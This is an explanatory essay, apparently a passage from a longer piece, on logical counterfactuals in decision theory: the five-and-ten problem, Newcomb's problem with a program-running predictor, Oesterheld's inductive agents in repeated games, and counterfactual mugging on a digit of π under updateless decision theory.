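One proposal is to trust the conclusion with the shortest proof. This works for the two bills, because the correct payoffs follow from a few lines of code. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that we can replace that code with an equivalent program that is harder to predict, and the shortest proof will then be spurious.

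*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent choosing between two options. Option 1 pays $10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and nothing if they aren't, while option 2 pays $5. Mathematicians generally believe the axioms are consistent, so option 1 should be better. But the agent takes option 1 only if the axioms prove that doing so pays $10. If the axioms proved this, they would also prove that the agent takes option 1 and gets $10, and therefore that they are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so the agent takes option 2.

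If the agent had taken option 1, it would have done so only because the axioms proved that option 1 pays $10. They can prove this only if they are inconsistent, in which case option 1 pays nothing. This gives a short proof that the agent gets $0 if it takes option 1, although the option would in fact have paid $10. The post argues that we should trust our intuition over the proof.

### A predictor that runs the program

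The question has practical consequences when someone else can predict the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

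| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in each column. Savage's businessman would buy whichever candidate won, so he buys, and the same reasoning tells the agent to take both boxes. But the businessman's purchase doesn't affect the election. If the predictor works by running the agent's own program, the closed box is always empty when the agent takes both boxes and always full when it takes only the closed one, so two of the four cells in the table are impossible.

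In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) writes this version of Newcomb's problem as a short program that calls the agent's code twice, once to fill the box and once to make the choice. From this program alone, the agent can prove that taking one box brings $1,000,000 and that taking both brings $1,000. The chicken rule ensures that it can't prove any other payoffs, so it takes one box. Decision theorists still disagree about Newcomb's problem. Those who would take both boxes can correctly say that the money is already in place and that nothing the agent does now will move it, but a program that takes both boxes will always find the closed box empty.

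Oesterheld and colleagues show that their agents also learn to take one box if they face the problem repeatedly. When an agent follows a hypothesis that recommends taking only the closed box and promises $1,000,000 (with all sums scaled to lie between 0 and 1), it always receives that amount. When it tests a hypothesis that recommends both boxes and promises $1,001,000, it receives only $1,000. The agent never has to estimate what an option it didn't take would have paid.

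Many other theories of learning judge an agent by its regret, which is how much more it could have earned with different choices. Oesterheld's group gives an example in which minimizing regret is a bad idea. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 25 cents plus p × 50 cents, and option 2 pays p × 25 cents more than option 1. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 75 cents but has a regret of 25 cents, because option 2 would have paid $1. An agent that always takes option 2 earns only 25 cents but has no regret, because option 1 would have paid the same.

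### Two learners in a game

In a game, each player is part of the other's environment, and each may be trying to predict the other. Oesterheld and colleagues study two of their agents playing the same game repeatedly. The game has finitely many moves and payoffs between 0 and 1, and each agent seeks only its reward in the current round. A player's guaranteed payoff is the most it can be sure of getting from a single move, whatever the other player does.

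Their folk theorem has two parts:

- Take any pattern of joint play, meaning any set of frequencies for the pairs of moves, that gives each player more than its guaranteed payoff on average. For any two sets of hypotheses, there are boundedly rational inductive agents covering those sets whose play settles as close as we like to that pattern.
- If each agent's hypotheses include at least the very simplest ones, such as "always make this move", then each agent's average reward in the long run is at least its guaranteed payoff.

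An example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. Suppose the payoffs to one player, in cents, are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 60 | 0 |
| Defect | 100 | 20 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so standard theory recommends it. If both players defect, each gets 20 cents, which is also the guaranteed payoff. Mutual cooperation pays each player more than that, 60 cents, so by the theorem two of these agents can cooperate almost all the time.

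Suppose both agents always estimate their reward at 50 cents. In 95% of rounds, they cooperate and test nothing. In the remaining rounds, whose timing no hypothesis can predict, one agent tests hypotheses that predict a reward above 50 cents while the other defects. The tester gets 20 cents if it defects and nothing if it cooperates, so the reward in every test is at least 30 cents below the prediction, which is enough reason to keep rejecting all these hypotheses. Each agent's average reward is at least 0.95 × 60 = 57 cents, so neither overestimates its reward.

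A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 90 cents would have earned that much in an ordinary round, but the agent tests it only when the other player is also defecting. Cooperation therefore depends on this convenient timing of the tests. The theorem shows that such agents exist, but it doesn't show that two agents learning separately would come to cooperate. It also allows a pair in which both defect in about nine rounds out of ten and both cooperate in the tenth, earning an average of about 24 cents each per round. Oesterheld's group leaves open whether the frequencies of play converge to any standard game-theoretic equilibrium.

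In the usual folk theorems, players cooperate now because they care about later rounds. These agents don't, which makes their cooperation more remarkable but also more dependent on how they test.

### The predictor's bet on a digit of π

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a harder problem, based on one by Wei Dai. A predictor computes the millionth digit of π. If the digit is even, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 had the digit been even. The agent can't compute the digit beforehand but has plenty of time to do so once the predictor asks. Suppose the predictor asks for the $100, and the agent confirms that the digit is even. Should it pay?

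Before computing the digit, the agent assigns a credence of 1/2 to its being odd and 1/2 to its being even. The expected value of being an agent that pays is then 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while the expected value of being one that refuses is $0. After computing the digit, the agent knows that paying costs $100 and gains it nothing.

In the best argument for paying, the agent must write a program to face the predictor in its place. Its only decision is whether the program pays, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Anyone willing to bet on digits of π should accept, and so should write a program that pays even after proving that the digit is even. If the agent itself would refuse to pay in that position, it has a reason to replace itself with a program that pays, which suggests that something is wrong with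 how it decides.

Sticking to an earlier plan can also be worthwhile when the uncertainty is about ordinary chance. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how she reasons, then states his credence p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows her low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob infers that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on each high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob's credence stays at 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. She therefore does better by planning to hide every card, even though showing a low card would save her 25 cents once she has drawn it. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai originated, generalises this to the rule that an agent should do whatever its earlier self would have committed to doing.

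The best argument for refusing is that the digit was never going to be odd. Alice could have drawn a high card, but there is no consistent state in which the agent gets the $10,000. The post compares paying to handing over money because 2 + 2 = 4. If paying is right for the millionth digit, an agent that starts out unsure of some simple sum should keep honouring bets on the wrong answer forever. One commenter adds that the plan depends on when the agent makes it, because an agent that had been able to compute the digit slightly earlier would never have committed to paying. Demski and Garrabrant mention the related difficulty that an earlier self can't plan for possibilities it hasn't thought of.

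The problem may not even be well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do after *verifying* that it is even, though no correct calculation could show this. Another commenter suggests using the shortest proof again, which has the same drawbacks as before. The predictor could instead run the agent's program and tell it that the digit is even, which makes the prediction straightforward if the agent believes what it is told. But an agent that does its own calculation would find that this is false.

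*The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* suggests asking how the predictor came to pick this calculation. If it picked a position in π at random, other positions really do have odd digits, so the problem is much like Alice's and paying is a sensible policy. If it would have picked this digit in any case, the argument for paying relies on a credence that the agent has since corrected, and refusing seems more reasonable. But someone who refuses for this reason has to accept that, before knowing the digit, he would have wanted to be someone who pays.

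### Which theories can describe these choices?

Savage's theory can describe these cases only from the outside, by treating whole programs as the acts. This immediately gives the right answer for the two bills. For the digit of π, an omniscient outsider knows that the digit is even and picks the program that refuses to pay. Russell and Subramanian's designer also chooses between programs, and her environment can include a predictor that reads the program. If she assigns credence 1/2 to each of odd and even, she picks the program that pays. But Oesterheld and colleagues warn that the designer may face the same paradoxes herself, for example if someone predicts which program she will choose.

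Hacking's axioms let an agent treat its own choice as open until it has worked out what it will do. The agent avoids dividing by zero until then, but the axioms don't specify what would follow from each choice. Lipman could represent the program that takes the $5 by adding an impossible state in which the $10 bill is worth less, but this would not show that the program has made an error.

Good's theorem doesn't apply to the predictor's bet. By its earlier credences, an agent that will refuse after seeing the digit would be $4,950 better off if it had to answer without seeing it. Free information is harmful here because the predictor's payment depends on what the agent would do with the information.

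Oesterheld's theory can describe a repeated version of the bet, and whether the agent pays depends on when it chooses. Suppose it chooses after seeing each digit. If it reliably paid, a hypothesis that promised $10,000 for odd digits would be accurate, and so would one that recommended refusing to pay for even digits and promised $0. The agent's estimates would have to match both promises, so it would overestimate its reward by $100 every time it paid, which the theory doesn't allow in the long run. But if the agent has to submit a program before each digit is known, and can't predict the digits, it learns to submit one that pays.

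Solving the five-and-ten problem would require proving that some computable agent, able to reason freely about its own code, takes the best option whenever its payoff depends only on what it does. The agent shouldn't need an oracle, a lucky search order or a rule that keeps it from knowing its own choice. The predictor's bet also needs a definition of what the agent would have done if the digit had been different. With that definition, one could try to support paying by proving that every agent that acts on its newest credences would want to rewrite itself, or support refusing by proving that no agent can keep its old credences without picking an arbitrary moment at which to fix them.
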